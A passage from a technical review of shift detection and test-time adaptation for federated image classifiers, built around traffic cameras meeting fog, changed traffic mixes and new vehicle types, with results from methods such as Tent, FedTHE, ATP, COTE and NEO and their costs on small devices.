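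Smaller changes to the labelling rule mostly went undetected. In a test where the boundary between the classes moved in small steps, five detectors missed all 45 changes and two caught one each. The most sensitive detector caught 19 but raised 37 false alarms. Missing these changes did little harm, since a single shared model stayed above 90% accuracy throughout.

Detecting a shift late does more damage in a federation than on a single device. In one run, a client sent the server another update after its labels had swapped but before its detector flagged the change. The accuracy of the shared model for the old labels fell from 89% to 82%. When another client later returned to the old labels, that model no longer suited it, so the server created a third model, although there were only two labelling rules. A client that finds signs of a possible shift should therefore stop sending updates immediately,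 even if it waits for more evidence before doing anything else.

### Choosing a response

An MMD alarm doesn't identify the kind of shift. Suppose one feature is about 0 for cars and 4 for buses. If buses go from 10% to 60% of traffic, the feature's average rises from 0.4 to 2.4, although cars and buses look the same as before. This label shift would cause a large change in both MMD and the unlabelled part of a FLUX description, so a camera using either could easily treat it as fog.

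The kind matters because each response suits some shifts and makes others worse:

| Response | Suits | What goes wrong if the kind is misjudged |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain on unfamiliar images | Semantic shift, such as scooters | In fog, the camera rejects many vehicles it could have classified. After a change of labelling rule, it rejects nothing and keeps giving outdated answers. |
| Switch to an existing model | Covariate shift that other clients have met, such as mist, or a class mix that another model already suits | No existing model has an output for scooters. If extra buses caused the alarm, a clear street may end up with a model for fog. |
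| Adapt without labels | Covariate shift that no existing model covers, or label shift if the method corrects only the class proportions | The model may learn to call scooters bicycles with growing confidence. After a change of labelling rule, it reinforces the old one. |
| Ask for labels | Concept shift, or a new class that needs a name | Morning fog may clear before the labels arrive. Retraining on a few labels from one foggy hour can harm performance on ordinary traffic. |

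Mistaking label shift for covariate shift can make a model much less accurate. A simple correction for fog moves the average feature back to its old value. In the example with extra buses, that means subtracting 2 from every image's feature, which puts cars at −2 and buses at 2, with the buses exactly on the boundary. The model made almost no mistakes before the correction, but with some random variation it would now misclassify about half the buses, or 30% of all traffic. More sophisticated methods of adapting without labels reduce this risk, and Fed-ADE uses signals of shift to adjust how a client adapts, but they all still depend on assumptions about what has changed.

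A camera can tentatively identify the kind of shift. It can compare the features separately for each predicted class. If cars still look like July's cars and buses like July's buses, label shift is the likely explanation. If every class has moved and nearby cameras report the same, the cause is probably the weather. A small group of images that resemble one another but no known class suggests a new kind of vehicle. These checks use the model's predictions, so they become less reliable in thick fog, when the predictions are often wrong.

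It makes sense to start with responses that are easy to undo. The camera can immediately abstain on the most unfamiliar images and try an existing model if one is close enough. It should adapt its own model only after saving a copy. Meanwhile, someone should label a small random sample of images. The sample has to include images that look familiar, because those are the ones the model gets wrong after the labelling rule changes.

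## Adapting one device on unlabelled data

When the November fog arrives, camera B can try to correct its model using the unlabelled images it collects. The federation can prepare a model while labels are available, and each device can then adapt it without exchanging anything further. Most methods for doing this build on re-estimating normalisation statistics and minimising entropy, two techniques from centralised learning.

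### Re-estimating normalisation statistics

Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which keep the features inside the network on a standard scale. For a feature with value $z$, such a layer computes

$$\hat z = \gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the feature's mean and standard deviation, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned. During training, the layer computes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from each batch of images and keeps a running average. In use, it normally relies on the stored averages.

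Those averages describe clear weather. Suppose that in those conditions a feature has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, and a certain truck gives 14. The layer turns this into (14 − 10)/4 = 1, before applying $\gamma$ and $\beta$. If fog halves every value, the same truck gives 7, which becomes (7 − 10)/4 = −0.75 and may look like a different vehicle. But fog also halves the mean to 5 and the standard deviation to 2, and using these values gives (7 − 5)/2 = 1 again.

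The device therefore replaces the stored statistics, fully or partly, with those of its new images:

$$\mu \leftarrow (1-m)\,\mu_{\text{stored}} + m\,\mu_{\text{new}}$$

It updates the variance in the same way. With $m = 1$ the old values disappear, while a smaller $m$ is safer when there are few new images. The update needs no labels or gradients. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020) proposed this kind of blend for corrupted images. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) found that about 32 images were enough. The update raised the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on corrupted ImageNet photographs from 39.2% to 48.7%.

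The correction is exact only if the fog shifts and rescales each feature. It can't recover a distant bicycle that the fog has hidden completely.

### Minimising entropy

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, added a second step. After re-estimating the statistics, Tent adjusts $\gamma$ and $\beta$ to make the model's predictions more confident. For a batch of $B$ images with predictions $p_1, \dots, p_B$, it takes a gradient step to lower the average entropy,

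$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ent}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} H(p_i)$$

All the other weights stay fixed.

Suppose the model gives a vehicle in fog a probability of 0.6 for car and 0.4 for truck. The entropy, $H$, is 0.67. Its slope with respect to the logit of class $c$ is $-p_c(\log p_c + H)$, which is −0.10 for car and +0.10 for truck, so raising the car logit and lowering the truck logit reduces the entropy. When the probabilities reach 0.9 for car and 0.1 for truck, the entropy is 0.33. This calculation doesn't use the correct label. If the vehicle is a truck, the same change raises the usual training loss, $-\log p_{\text{truck}}$, from 0.92 to 2.30.

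Tent can still help overall because all images share the same $\gamma$ and $\beta$. If most predictions are right, the useful updates can outweigh the harmful ones.

Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested both tools on CIFAR-10-C with 15 types of corruption at five severities, using batches of 200 images:

| Severity | No adaptation | New statistics only | Tent |
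|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.9% | 90.4% | 90.9% |
| 3 | 74.9% | 86.5% | 87.6% |
| 5 | 56.5% | 79.6% | 81.4% |

Averaged over all five severities, Tent gained 13.3 points and new statistics alone gained 12.2, so the entropy step added only 1.1 points. The gains varied with the type of corruption, with 26 to 28 points for noise but only about 5 for weather.

In six or seven of the 75 conditions, adapting made the model slightly worse. These were mostly mild changes in appearance, including the lightest level of fog, where the original model was already at least 90% accurate. For example, Tent lost 1.1 points on slightly brightened images. Camera B would probably do better to wait for a clear alarm than to adapt at the first sign of haze.

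### Collapse, small batches and uneven traffic

A model that calls every vehicle a car with complete confidence has zero entropy, the best possible result by Tent's measure. Kang and Guo (2026), in *CAMA*, explain how vision-language models reach this state. Corruption makes the features of different images more alike, so the predictions lean towards the same few classes, and minimising entropy strengthens the lean. They prove that if every image in a batch has the same top class $k$, the average probability of that class is at least

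$$\bar p_k \ge e^{-\mathcal{L}_{\text{ent}}}$$

At an average entropy of 0.33, class $k$ has at least 72% of the probability. At 0.05 it has at least 95%.

A common remedy rewards variety across the batch by maximising $H(\bar p) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{ent}}$, where $\bar p$ is the average prediction. Predictions of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) score about 0.37, while two predictions of (0.9, 0.1) score zero. But if corruption has made all the predictions nearly identical, the score is close to zero whichever class dominates, so it does not prevent collapse. CAMA therefore also pulls $\bar p$ towards a class mix that it estimates from the first batches. It had the highest accuracy in 20 of 21 combinations of model and benchmark.

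*Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026) instead balances how much each predicted class contributes to the update. It worked with batches as small as one image, but its estimate of the class mix can deteriorate when the real mix is skewed or the batch is much smaller than the number of classes. CAMA has a related weakness because it fixes its reference mix early in the stream. If the first batches come from a night of lorry traffic, the reference could bias the model during the morning rush.

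In tests by Guha Majumdar and Saha, Tent showed no sign of collapse over 256 batches of heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images. However, a camera that takes one image every ten seconds would fill 256 batches of 32 in less than a day. CIFAR-10 also has equal numbers of images in every class, whereas a road camera would see some classes more often than others.

Uneven traffic also distorts the normalisation statistics, for the same reason that re-centring the features failed in the earlier example with extra buses. *Adaptive Test-Time Personalization for Federated Learning* (Bao, Wei and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect on CIFAR-10 clients where two of the ten classes made up 80% of the images. Recomputing the statistics lowered accuracy from 73.0% to 54.5%, and Tent lowered it to 50.1%. Sampling images over a longer period helps with brief runs of similar vehicles, but not at a bus station,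 where most of the traffic is always buses.

*Adapt in the Wild* (2025) mixed 15 corruptions in one stream and found that a batch of 64 images was no longer enough to estimate the normalisation statistics. Larger batches helped, but the model still did worse than when it adapted to each corruption separately. Group normalisation avoids this problem by computing the mean and variance within each image. It has no stored statistics to re-estimate, so only the entropy step remains.

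### FedTHE: mixing two final layers

*Federated Test-Time Adaptive Face Presentation Attack Detection with Dual-Phase Privacy Preservation* (2021), an early federated use of these tools, trained a detector of fake faces across several data centres and then minimised entropy on each user's images. Three methods designed more specifically for federations followed in 2023. They differ mainly in how much of the model they change.

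FedTHE, by Jiang and Lin (2023), in *Test-Time Robust Personalization for Federated Learning*, changes a single number. Federated training has to supply a feature extractor, a shared final layer and a personal final layer that each client trains on its own labelled data. For camera A, the shared layer covers all four classes, while the personal one has learned only from cars and trucks. If their logits are $\hat y_g$ and $\hat y_l$, the prediction is

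$$\hat y = e\,\hat y_g + (1-e)\,\hat y_l,$$

and the device chooses $e$, between 0 and 1, separately for each image.

Minimising entropy alone would favour whichever layer is more confident. When a bus passes camera A, that may well be the personal layer, which confidently calls it a truck. FedTHE therefore also compares the image's features with two averages from training, the client's own $h_l$ and the federation's $h_g$:

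$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FA}} = e\,\|h' - h_g\| + (1-e)\,\|h' - h_l\|$$

If $h'$ is 2 units from the federation's average and 5 from the camera's own average, the loss is $5 - 3e$, so minimising it shifts weight to the shared layer. The distance comparison has more influence when the two layers disagree, and entropy has more when they agree.

Jiang and Lin tested a small network on CIFAR-10 clients with very uneven classes ($\alpha = 0.1$):

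| Test images | Shared FedAvg model | Personalised model, not adapted | FedTHE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client's own | 64.3% | 87.8% | 89.6% |
| Client's own, corrupted | 52.1% | 80.9% | 81.6% |
| Other clients' | 64.3% | 32.6% | 57.1% |
| Newly collected photographs | 50.1% | 81.0% | 80.9% |
| Mixture of the above | 57.7% | 70.6% | 72.1% |

FedTHE's large gain is on other clients' images, where it recovers most of the accuracy that personalisation had lost. The shared model is even more accurate on those images without any adaptation. On corrupted images, FedTHE gains less than one point, so it wouldn't help much with fog.

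FedTHE's first four results average 77.3%, but its accuracy is only 72.1% when the same kinds of image arrive mixed together. The unadapted model scores 70.6% either way. FedTHE probably loses accuracy on the mixture because $h'$ is only one-tenth the current image and nine-tenths a running average of earlier ones. It should therefore cope better with an hour of diverted buses than with a single bus among cars.

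### ATP: learning what to adapt

ATP, the method of Bao and colleagues, adapts most of the network but learns in advance how far each part should move. They call the parts modules, and a single batch-normalisation layer has four of them, the mean, the variance, $\gamma$ and $\beta$. After the global model is finished, the clients that still have labels learn one adaptation rate per module:

1. A client takes a batch of labelled images and ignores the labels. It computes a direction $h$ for each module. For weights, this is the direction that lowers entropy, and for normalisation statistics it is the difference between the new value and the stored one.
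2. It moves each module from its global value $w_G$ to $w_G + a h$, where $a$ is that module's current rate.
3. It then uses the labels to check the adapted model's predictions, and adjusts the rates to reduce the error.
4. The server averages the clients' rates.

A new device downloads the model and the rates, then applies steps 1 and 2 to its own unlabelled images. In the online version, it computes the directions for each batch from the original model and averages them over all batches so far. The total change therefore stays the size of one step, which makes the model less likely to drift towards collapse.

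The tests used 240 clients for training and 60 new ones, each with 200 unlabelled CIFAR-10 images. Compared with the unadapted model, the online version raised accuracy from 69.4% to 74.1% on new types of corruption, from 73.0% to 82.0% with uneven classes, and from 63.7% to 75.4% with both.

ATP learned positive rates for the normalisation statistics under corruption, but negative rates under uneven classes. The earlier example of a feature that is about 0 for cars and 4 for buses shows why a negative rate can help. When a diverted route raises the feature's average from 0.4 to 2.4, a rate of −0.2 lowers the stored mean to 0.0. Every vehicle then looks slightly more like a bus, which is the right adjustment when buses have become more common.

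However, the rates have to match the shift. Rates learned from corrupted images lowered accuracy on uneven classes from 73.0% to 65.1%, and rates learned from uneven classes lowered accuracy on corrupted images from 69.4% to 68.0%. Rates that Bao and colleagues learned from both shifts together improved accuracy on each. In summer, the city's cameras differ mostly in their traffic, so ATP could learn rates that lower accuracy in November. Adding artificial fog to some of the labelled summer images would be a sensible precaution.

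### FedICON: retraining the feature extractor

*Is Heterogeneity Notorious?* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduces FedICON, which updates the whole feature extractor. FedICON uses contrastive learning, which trains a network by comparing images with one another. During federated training, the extractor learns to give similar features to images with the same label. The clients then train a classifier on the extractor's features.

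On the device there are no labels, so FedICON makes an altered copy of each image and treats only that copy as a match. If the image has features $z$ and its copy has features $z'$, it minimises

$$-\log \frac{e^{z\cdot z'/\tau}}{\sum_{a} e^{z\cdot z_a/\tau}},$$

where $a$ runs over the other images and copies, including $z'$, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes them. Lowering this loss pulls the two versions together and pushes all other images away. On a road where nine in ten vehicles are cars, that means mostly pushing cars away from other cars, which could undo some of what the labels taught.

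In the main test, five clients each held digits in a different style, and the test images were corrupted. FedICON averaged 62.2% accuracy, against 55.0% for FedAvg and 59.1% for Tent applied to a FedAvg model. FedTHE averaged 54.8%, consistent with its small gain on corrupted images in its own tests. According to Tan and colleagues, adaptation on the device contributes about 1 to 5 points, so much of FedICON's lead comes from its federated training. They studied only changes in appearance, so the results provide no evidence about a change in traffic.

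### COTE: choosing between three prompts

COTE (Zhu, Bai and colleagues, 2026, *Controllable Federated Prompt Learning at Test Time*) adapts the text prompts of a vision-language model and keeps the image and text networks frozen. It uses three prompts. Training has to supply two of them, one that the clients learned together and a personal one that each client tuned on its own labelled images. The third is the fixed phrase "a photo of a", followed by the class name. A learned prompt has only 16 tokens of 512 numbers each.

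A device adapts as follows:

1. It predicts a class for each of its unlabelled images and measures how evenly the predictions are spread over the classes that occur.
2. If the spread is close to even, it favours the general prompts. Otherwise it favours the personal prompt.
3. It trains the chosen prompt on images with a top probability above 0.7, using the model's own predictions as labels. Here the general option is the shared prompt.
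4. For each remaining image it makes 64 altered copies and tunes a prompt on a few of them. Here the general option is the fixed phrase.

(The printed loss for step 4 would raise entropy on the least certain copies. The method that this step builds on lowers entropy on the most certain ones, so the formula may be a misprint.)

The main test divided CIFAR-100 among 20 clients with $\alpha = 0.01$, which left each with about five main classes:

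| Test images | Shared prompt | Personal prompt, not adapted | Personal prompt with Tent | COTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client's own | 62.5% | 95.7% | 94.9% | 96.2% |
| Client's own, corrupted | 31.6% | 77.4% | 50.5% | 79.1% |
| Other clients' | 62.3% | 22.1% | 9.4% | 42.3% |
| Mixture | 52.1% | 65.0% | 53.2% | 66.7% |

COTE averages 71.1% over these four tests, 6 points above the unadapted personal prompt. Nearly all of this gain comes from other clients' images, where the shared prompt is still 20 points better. As with FedTHE, the gain shrinks to under 2 points when the three kinds of image arrive mixed. A single measure of spread for the whole set doesn't show which images came from elsewhere.

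COTE's choice of prompt also assumes that a client's own images are unevenly spread over the classes. In the benchmark, $\alpha = 0.01$ makes the spread very uneven, so an even spread is a good sign that images come from other clients. But a camera whose normal traffic is half cars and half trucks would also have an even spread, and COTE would favour the general prompts even for that camera's usual images.

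Adaptation has less accuracy to recover when the skew is milder. At $\alpha = 1.0$, the supplement to *Controllable Federated Prompt Learning at Test Time* reports that COTE raised accuracy on corrupted images from 41.1% to 45.6% but lowered it on other clients' images from 76.3% to 74.2%. In the same test, Tent reduced accuracy on corrupted images from 41.1% to 9.0%, so entropy minimisation can do far more harm than it did on CIFAR-10-C, where the losses were small.

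### FedPAT: using relations between classes

*FedPAT* (2026) builds on the observation that relations between classes are more stable than the features themselves. Fog may change the features of trucks and buses a lot, but trucks probably still resemble buses more than they resemble bicycles. During training, each client computes a prototype, or average feature vector, for each of its classes, and the server combines the prototypes into a map of how similar the classes are. A new device needs this map and the trained model. It uses the map to let its predictions for similar classes influence one another, and combines the result with the model's ordinary output. It then adapts with a light optimisation step on its unlabelled images.

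FedPAT reportedly outperforms earlier federated and centralised methods across several kinds of shift, though its abstract doesn't give the size of the gain. *FedTopo* (2026), which shares class relations for a different purpose, offers some separate support for the premise. Average inconsistency between clients was about a quarter lower for relations (0.126) than for prototypes (0.163), although a few clients with very few classes were exceptions.

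This comparison was between clients during training, and severe fog is a harder test. If fog hides windows and wheels, a bus and a truck may become much more alike than they were in summer. The city's classifier also has little structure to use, because its four classes have only six pairwise relations, while the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 have 4,950.

### When unknown classes enter the stream

When scooters appear in the stream, minimising entropy makes the model more confident that they are bicycles, so they become harder to detect. The update also changes parameters that the model uses for every other vehicle.

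The obvious solution is to filter the images before adapting. *Towards Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation Utilizing the Wisdom of Crowds in Entropy Minimization* (2023), the first study of this problem, drops an image if adaptation has lowered the model's confidence in its original prediction. The filter reduced Tent's error rate by 49%. *Unified Entropy Optimization for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) goes further with UniEnt, which lowers entropy on images that look known and raises it on the rest. Raising entropy pushes a scooter's probabilities towards 25% for each of the four classes, as FOSTER's rejection penalty does.

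But fog makes familiar vehicles look unfamiliar too. *Stabilizing Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation via Primary-Auxiliary Filtering and Knowledge-Integrated Prediction* (2025) tested UniEnt on a stream of corrupted CIFAR-100 images and corrupted textures. UniEnt's filter relies on knowledge from the original training data, and it wrongly treated more than half of the known images as unknown. UniEnt then trained the model to be unsure about them. At camera B, the same error would raise the entropy of the model's predictions on foggy cars, which the model needs to learn to classify.

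Entropy is also a weak basis for a filter. *Reliable Neural Collapse Approximation for Open-World Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) shows that known and unknown images overlap heavily in entropy, so its method instead keeps images whose features are close to a class prototype. *Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (Hu, Bian and colleagues, 2026) combines both kinds of evidence, measuring similarity to the known classes with a frozen copy of the original model and uncertainty with the adapting model. Like UniEnt, its method lowers entropy for known images and raises it for unknown ones. It beat the strongest alternatives by 2.1 points on the CIFAR benchmarks and 1.3 on TinyImageNet in OSCR, a metric that rewards a model for classifying known images correctly while rejecting unknown ones.

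The value of filtering also depends on how common unknown classes are. Suppose a filter drops 80% of unknown images but also half of the known ones. If 10 of 1,000 images show scooters, an unknown class, the filter keeps 495 known images and two scooters. The share of scooters falls from 1% to 0.4%, a small benefit for losing half the usable data. If half the images are unknown, their share falls from 50% to 29%, a much larger benefit. In both cases, leaving doubtful images out of the update seems safer than raising their prediction entropy, because a car wrongly rejected as unknown does no direct harm if it is left out.

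A filter can also stop adaptation almost entirely. Guha Majumdar and Saha tested EATA, which skips uncertain or repetitive images, and it performed almost exactly like new statistics alone. Their settings probably explain this. Their version skips an image if its prediction has a cosine similarity above 0.05 with the average of earlier predictions. With ten equally common classes, that average is about 0.1 for each class, and every prediction has a similarity of at least 0.32 with it. The filter would therefore reject nearly everything after the first batch, so this result is poor evidence against filtering in general.

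Leaving an image out of the entropy loss doesn't remove it from the batch-normalisation statistics, because the network normally computes those while processing the whole batch. To exclude the scooter images from the statistics, the camera has to filter them out and then run the remaining images through the network again.

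## Memory, computing and communication on edge devices

Each traffic camera's computer classifies vehicles all day, so detection and adaptation must fit in the memory and time left over. Most detection methods fit easily because they reuse the ordinary forward pass, in which an image goes through the network layer by layer. Methods that compute gradients, such as Tent, also need a backward pass, which takes much more memory.

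### Why gradients take memory

If a device runs only a forward pass, it can delete each layer's output (its activations) once the next layer has used it. A backward pass goes through the layers in reverse order and needs those activations again. Tent trains only $\gamma$ and $\beta$, a small share of the parameters, but its memory use does not fall in proportion. The gradient of $\gamma$ in each normalisation layer depends on that layer's input, so the device still has to keep these inputs for the backward pass.

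Take a small network with 20 convolutional layers, each followed by batch normalisation. Every layer outputs 32 channels of 32 × 32 values, which take 0.13 MB per image at four bytes each. With 3 × 3 filters, the weights take 0.74 MB. A forward pass holds about two layers' activations at a time, while Tent holds all 20:

| Batch size | Forward pass only | Tent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 + 0.26 = 1.0 MB | 0.74 + 2.6 = 3.4 MB |
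| 64 | 0.74 + 16.8 = 17.5 MB | 0.74 + 167.8 = 168.5 MB |

These figures exclude the temporary memory for the gradients themselves. A detector needs only 1.0 MB however many images arrive, because it can score them one at a time.

The backward pass also takes time. According to *AdaShadow* (2024), it requires twice the computation of a forward pass because it calculates gradients for both activations and parameters. If the device then classifies the same batch again with the adapted model, the total computation equals roughly four forward passes, and no image gets its final prediction until adaptation finishes. Tent needs somewhat less computation because most of its parameters stay fixed.

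Testing a whole window for shift takes very little computation by comparison. For two windows of 400 images, with 512 features per image, comparing every image in one window with every image in the other takes about 82 million multiplications. ResNet-18 needs about 1.8 billion to classify one photograph of the usual size.

A camera that took part in federated training has already run backward passes, so it has enough memory for Tent at the same batch size. But it may have trained overnight with nothing else running, whereas it has to adapt while classifying traffic.

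### How many images adaptation needs

Danilowski, Chatterjee and Ghosh (2025), in *BoTTA*, compared five adaptation methods under conditions typical of small devices. Instead of adapting continuously, the device stores some images, adapts once and then uses the fixed result. The most accurate method was usually SHOT, which groups images by their features and trains the network on the resulting pseudo-labels, meaning labels that come from the model itself. The table gives SHOT's approximate accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with heavy noise, and the time a camera would need to collect the images at one every ten seconds:

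| Stored images | Collection time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27% |
| 128 | 21 minutes | 37% |
| 256 | 43 minutes | 47% |
| 512 | 85 minutes | 61% |
| 8,192 | 23 hours | 74% |

Morning fog could clear before SHOT had enough images to be useful. Tent gained nothing with up to 512 images and reached only 46% with 8,192. However, Danilowski and colleagues didn't update the normalisation statistics at test time. This probably limited Tent's performance, since updating them accounted for most of its gain in Guha Majumdar and Saha's tests.

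The stored images don't have to cover every class. Adapting with SHOT on two of the ten classes raised accuracy over all ten from 27% to 57%. But the images do need to share one kind of shift. When Danilowski and colleagues mixed several kinds of corruption, SHOT did worse than the unadapted model on test images from all the corruptions. A camera that stores images from a clear afternoon into a foggy night should therefore separate them by condition before adapting. Separating them wouldn't help when fog, darkness and motion blur affect the same image. SHOT's accuracy fell from 79.9% with one corruption to 39.1% with three at once.

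On a Raspberry Pi 4B with 8 GB of memory, SHOT's peak memory was 1.08 times that of the unadapted model. This ratio looks small compared with the worked example, probably because the measurement includes the software that runs the model. If the unadapted model and that software together used 1 GB, an 8% increase would be 80 MB.

### Measurements on a smaller computer

Dong, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *LeanTTA*, used a Raspberry Pi Zero 2W, which has only 512 MB of memory. Their method, LeanTTA, adapts to one image at a time without gradients. At each normalisation layer, it blends 90% of the stored statistics with 10% of the new image's statistics. If the blend is still far from the stored values, LeanTTA moves it back towards them. It then resets the model before the next image. These are the results for ResNet-18 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images:

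| Method | Batch size | Accuracy, abrupt shifts | Accuracy, gradual shifts | Memory | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 1 | 76.3% | 76.3% | 44.7 MB | 0.11 s |
| Tent | 1 | 9.8% | 9.0% | 48.0 MB | 0.32 s |
| Tent | 64 | 69.6% | 78.4% | 101.1 MB | 0.83 s |
| EATA | 64 | 75.3% | 83.0% | 100.3 MB | 0.44 s |
| LeanTTA | 1 | 79.1% | 79.1% | 44.7 MB | 0.21 s |

Reducing Tent's batch to one image saves memory, but accuracy is then no better than chance. With large batches, EATA is the best choice for gradual shifts, such as slowly settling fog. LeanTTA improves accuracy less on these shifts, but it is the only method in the table that also helps when consecutive images have different corruptions.

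The figures in the memory column are probably too low for a real device. The 44.7 MB for the unadapted model matches the size of ResNet-18's 11.2 million weights at four bytes each, so it doesn't include activations. Tent's figures also rise by the same amount for each added image, which suggests that they were calculated rather than measured at peak use.

These results show that the number of weights in a network doesn't reliably predict how much memory adaptation needs. MobileNetV2, a network for mobile devices, has only 9 MB of weights, but Tent needs 466 MB to adapt it with a batch of 64, and the Pi Zero couldn't run this configuration. Differences in image size may explain part of the gap in memory use between the two networks.

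If one image arrived every ten seconds, most of the running times would be acceptable. CoTTA, which averages predictions over many altered copies of each image, would be too slow at 54 seconds per image. Methods that don't use gradients can also be slow. TEMA, which recalculates statistics over earlier images, took 3.9 seconds on ResNet-18 and 19.6 seconds on MobileNetV2.

None of these device tests measured energy. *Benchmarking Federated Learning in Edge Computing Environments* (Aribe and Cagande, 2026) ranks FedAvg as energy-efficient, but its figures are compiled from other papers and give energy use in watts, a unit of power. A method that draws more power for a shorter time can use less energy overall.

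### Storing a single vector

*NEO* (Murphy, Danilowski and colleagues, 2025) adapts a model with a single subtraction. It keeps a running average of the feature vectors from the final layer before the classifier and subtracts it from each new image's features. If clear-weather features average zero and fog adds the same vector to every image's features, the foggy average equals that vector, so subtracting it removes the shift. For ViT-Base, a network with 86 million parameters, storing the average takes about 3 KB.

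With 512 images per corruption, NEO raised ViT-Base's accuracy on corrupted ImageNet photographs from 55.6% to 59.2%. On foggy images, NEO raised accuracy from 65.8% to 71.2%, while Tent lowered it to 62.4%. Adapting on a single image raised accuracy by an average of 1.5 percentage points, and using more than 64 images added little. NEO didn't increase running time or peak memory on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer with a graphics processor, and it needed the fewest resources of the adaptation methods on a Raspberry Pi 4B.

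However, the choice depends on the network. ViT-Base has no batch normalisation. On ResNet-50, which has it, NEO raised accuracy in fog from 29.6% to only 33.0%, while Tent reached 57.4%. If the city's classifier uses batch normalisation, updating the normalisation statistics is probably the better option.

Uneven traffic could also cause trouble, for the same reason that re-centring failed in the earlier example with extra buses. Murphy and colleagues report that adapting on one class improved accuracy on the other 999, but this result excludes the class used to compute the average, which would probably lose the most accuracy.

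*Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Latent Subspace Coefficients Search* (2025) also avoids gradients and starts over for each image. The method takes 0.042 seconds per image, compared with 0.703 for CoTTA, but it uses 696 MB of memory, more than the Pi Zero has in total.

### Adapting 8-bit models

Small devices often run quantised models, which store each weight as an 8-bit integer instead of a 32-bit number. This cuts ResNet-18 from 44.7 MB to 11.2 MB but makes gradient steps difficult. If neighbouring integer values stand for weights 0.01 apart, a step of 0.0001 is rounded to zero.

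*Test-Time Model Adaptation for Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) estimates the gradient from two forward passes. The first computes the loss $\mathcal{L}$ with the current adjustable parameters $\theta$, and the second repeats this after a small random change $c\epsilon$:

$$\hat g = \frac{\mathcal{L}(\theta + c\epsilon) - \mathcal{L}(\theta)}{c}\,\epsilon$$

If a random change to the parameters lowers the loss from 0.67 to 0.65, the method moves the parameters in that direction. It stores no activations for a backward pass, but one random direction gives a noisy estimate of the gradient, so progress may take many images.

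LeanTTA also works on quantised models, with 78.8% accuracy against 75.9% without adaptation. Its computing overhead depends on the baseline. Engineers usually speed up a finished model by merging each normalisation layer into the convolution before it, but this removes the statistics that LeanTTA needs. A fully merged ResNet-18 took 0.065 seconds per image. Merging only the deeper half and adapting the rest took 0.118 seconds, 1.8 times as long, and raised accuracy by 3 points.

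Microcontrollers have even less working memory, usually under 1 MB. Even an 8-bit MobileNetV2 has 2.2 MB of weights. Dong and colleagues point to TinyTTA, a 2024 system for microcontrollers that adapts small classifiers attached at different depths of the network. The screening model in *CITADEL* is about 5 KB and would fit easily.

### Communication budgets

Suppose a federation has 100 classes and 512-dimensional features. One prototype per class takes 100 × 512 × 4 bytes, or about 0.2 MB. The table compares this with other messages over a slow connection of 1 megabit per second:

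| Message | Size | Upload time |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 4 bytes | Negligible |
| T-Digest with 250 clusters | 2 KB | 0.02 seconds |
| All ResNet-18 normalisation values | 77 KB | 0.6 seconds |
| 100 class prototypes | 0.2 MB | 1.6 seconds |
| Covariance matrix for Mahalanobis distance | 1 MB | 8 seconds |
| Complete ResNet-18 | 45 MB | 6 minutes |

For 300 cameras, exchanging models once in both directions transfers 27 GB, compared with 0.12 GB for prototypes. However, while prototypes can update a classifier that compares features, they can't improve the network that computes those features.

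Sending even a moderately sized model can use a lot of bandwidth if it happens often. In *FedCTTA* (Rajib, Iftee and colleagues, 2025), clients adapt their models locally and send them to a server, which combines similar ones. The server trains nothing and its memory use stays constant, whereas the server in an earlier method, FedTSA, trains 6.2 million parameters. This doesn't save the clients any bandwidth. A camera that sent ResNet-18 after every ten images would upload 39 GB a day.

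Clients that change only the normalisation layers could send just those values, because the server already has the rest of the model. The same camera would then upload 66 MB a day. The loss in accuracy may be small. With different shifts at different clients, Rajib and colleagues got 66.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C by updating only the normalisation layers and 66.2% by training all parameters. On CIFAR-100-C, they got 63.4% and 64.8%, respectively.

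### Intermittent connections

A camera without a connection can still score images, raise alarms and abstain. Losing the connection delays decisions that need the server, such as confirming that many cameras have detected fog.

In *Fed-ADE*'s image tests, 10% of clients take part in each round. If cameras could report alarms only in the rounds they took part in, and the city ran one round an hour, the average wait would be ten hours. One camera in ten would still be waiting after 22 hours. An alarm takes only a few bytes, so cameras should send it as soon as they have a connection.

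The server also has to allow for missing reports. The earlier rule for 300 cameras required ten alarms in the same window. Suppose fog covers 60 cameras but only 30 of the 300 report. About six alarms would arrive, so the server would usually miss the fog, even though four alarms from 30 reports would be very unlikely by chance. Treating a missing report as "no alarm" would be especially risky with solar-powered cameras, which may lose power in the same weather that causes the shift.

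One reason shared thresholds become outdated is that the data behind them age. If the server updates the threshold weekly from each camera's latest summary, and a random 10% of cameras report each week, about a third of the summaries are more than ten weeks old. A threshold computed in mid-November would still depend partly on summer images.

A device may also use a threshold that was set for a different version of its model. Suppose a camera installs a new model that lowers the scores of all familiar inputs by half a standard deviation, but doesn't receive the new threshold. If the scores are normally distributed, its false-alarm rate rises from 5% to about 13%. The server should therefore send the model and threshold together, with a shared version number.

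Local adaptation creates the same mismatch. One solution is to compute OOD scores with the original model. If adaptation changes only the normalisation layers, keeping both versions of ResNet-18 takes just 77 KB of extra storage on the camera, but each image needs two forward passes.

### Timings from simulated clients

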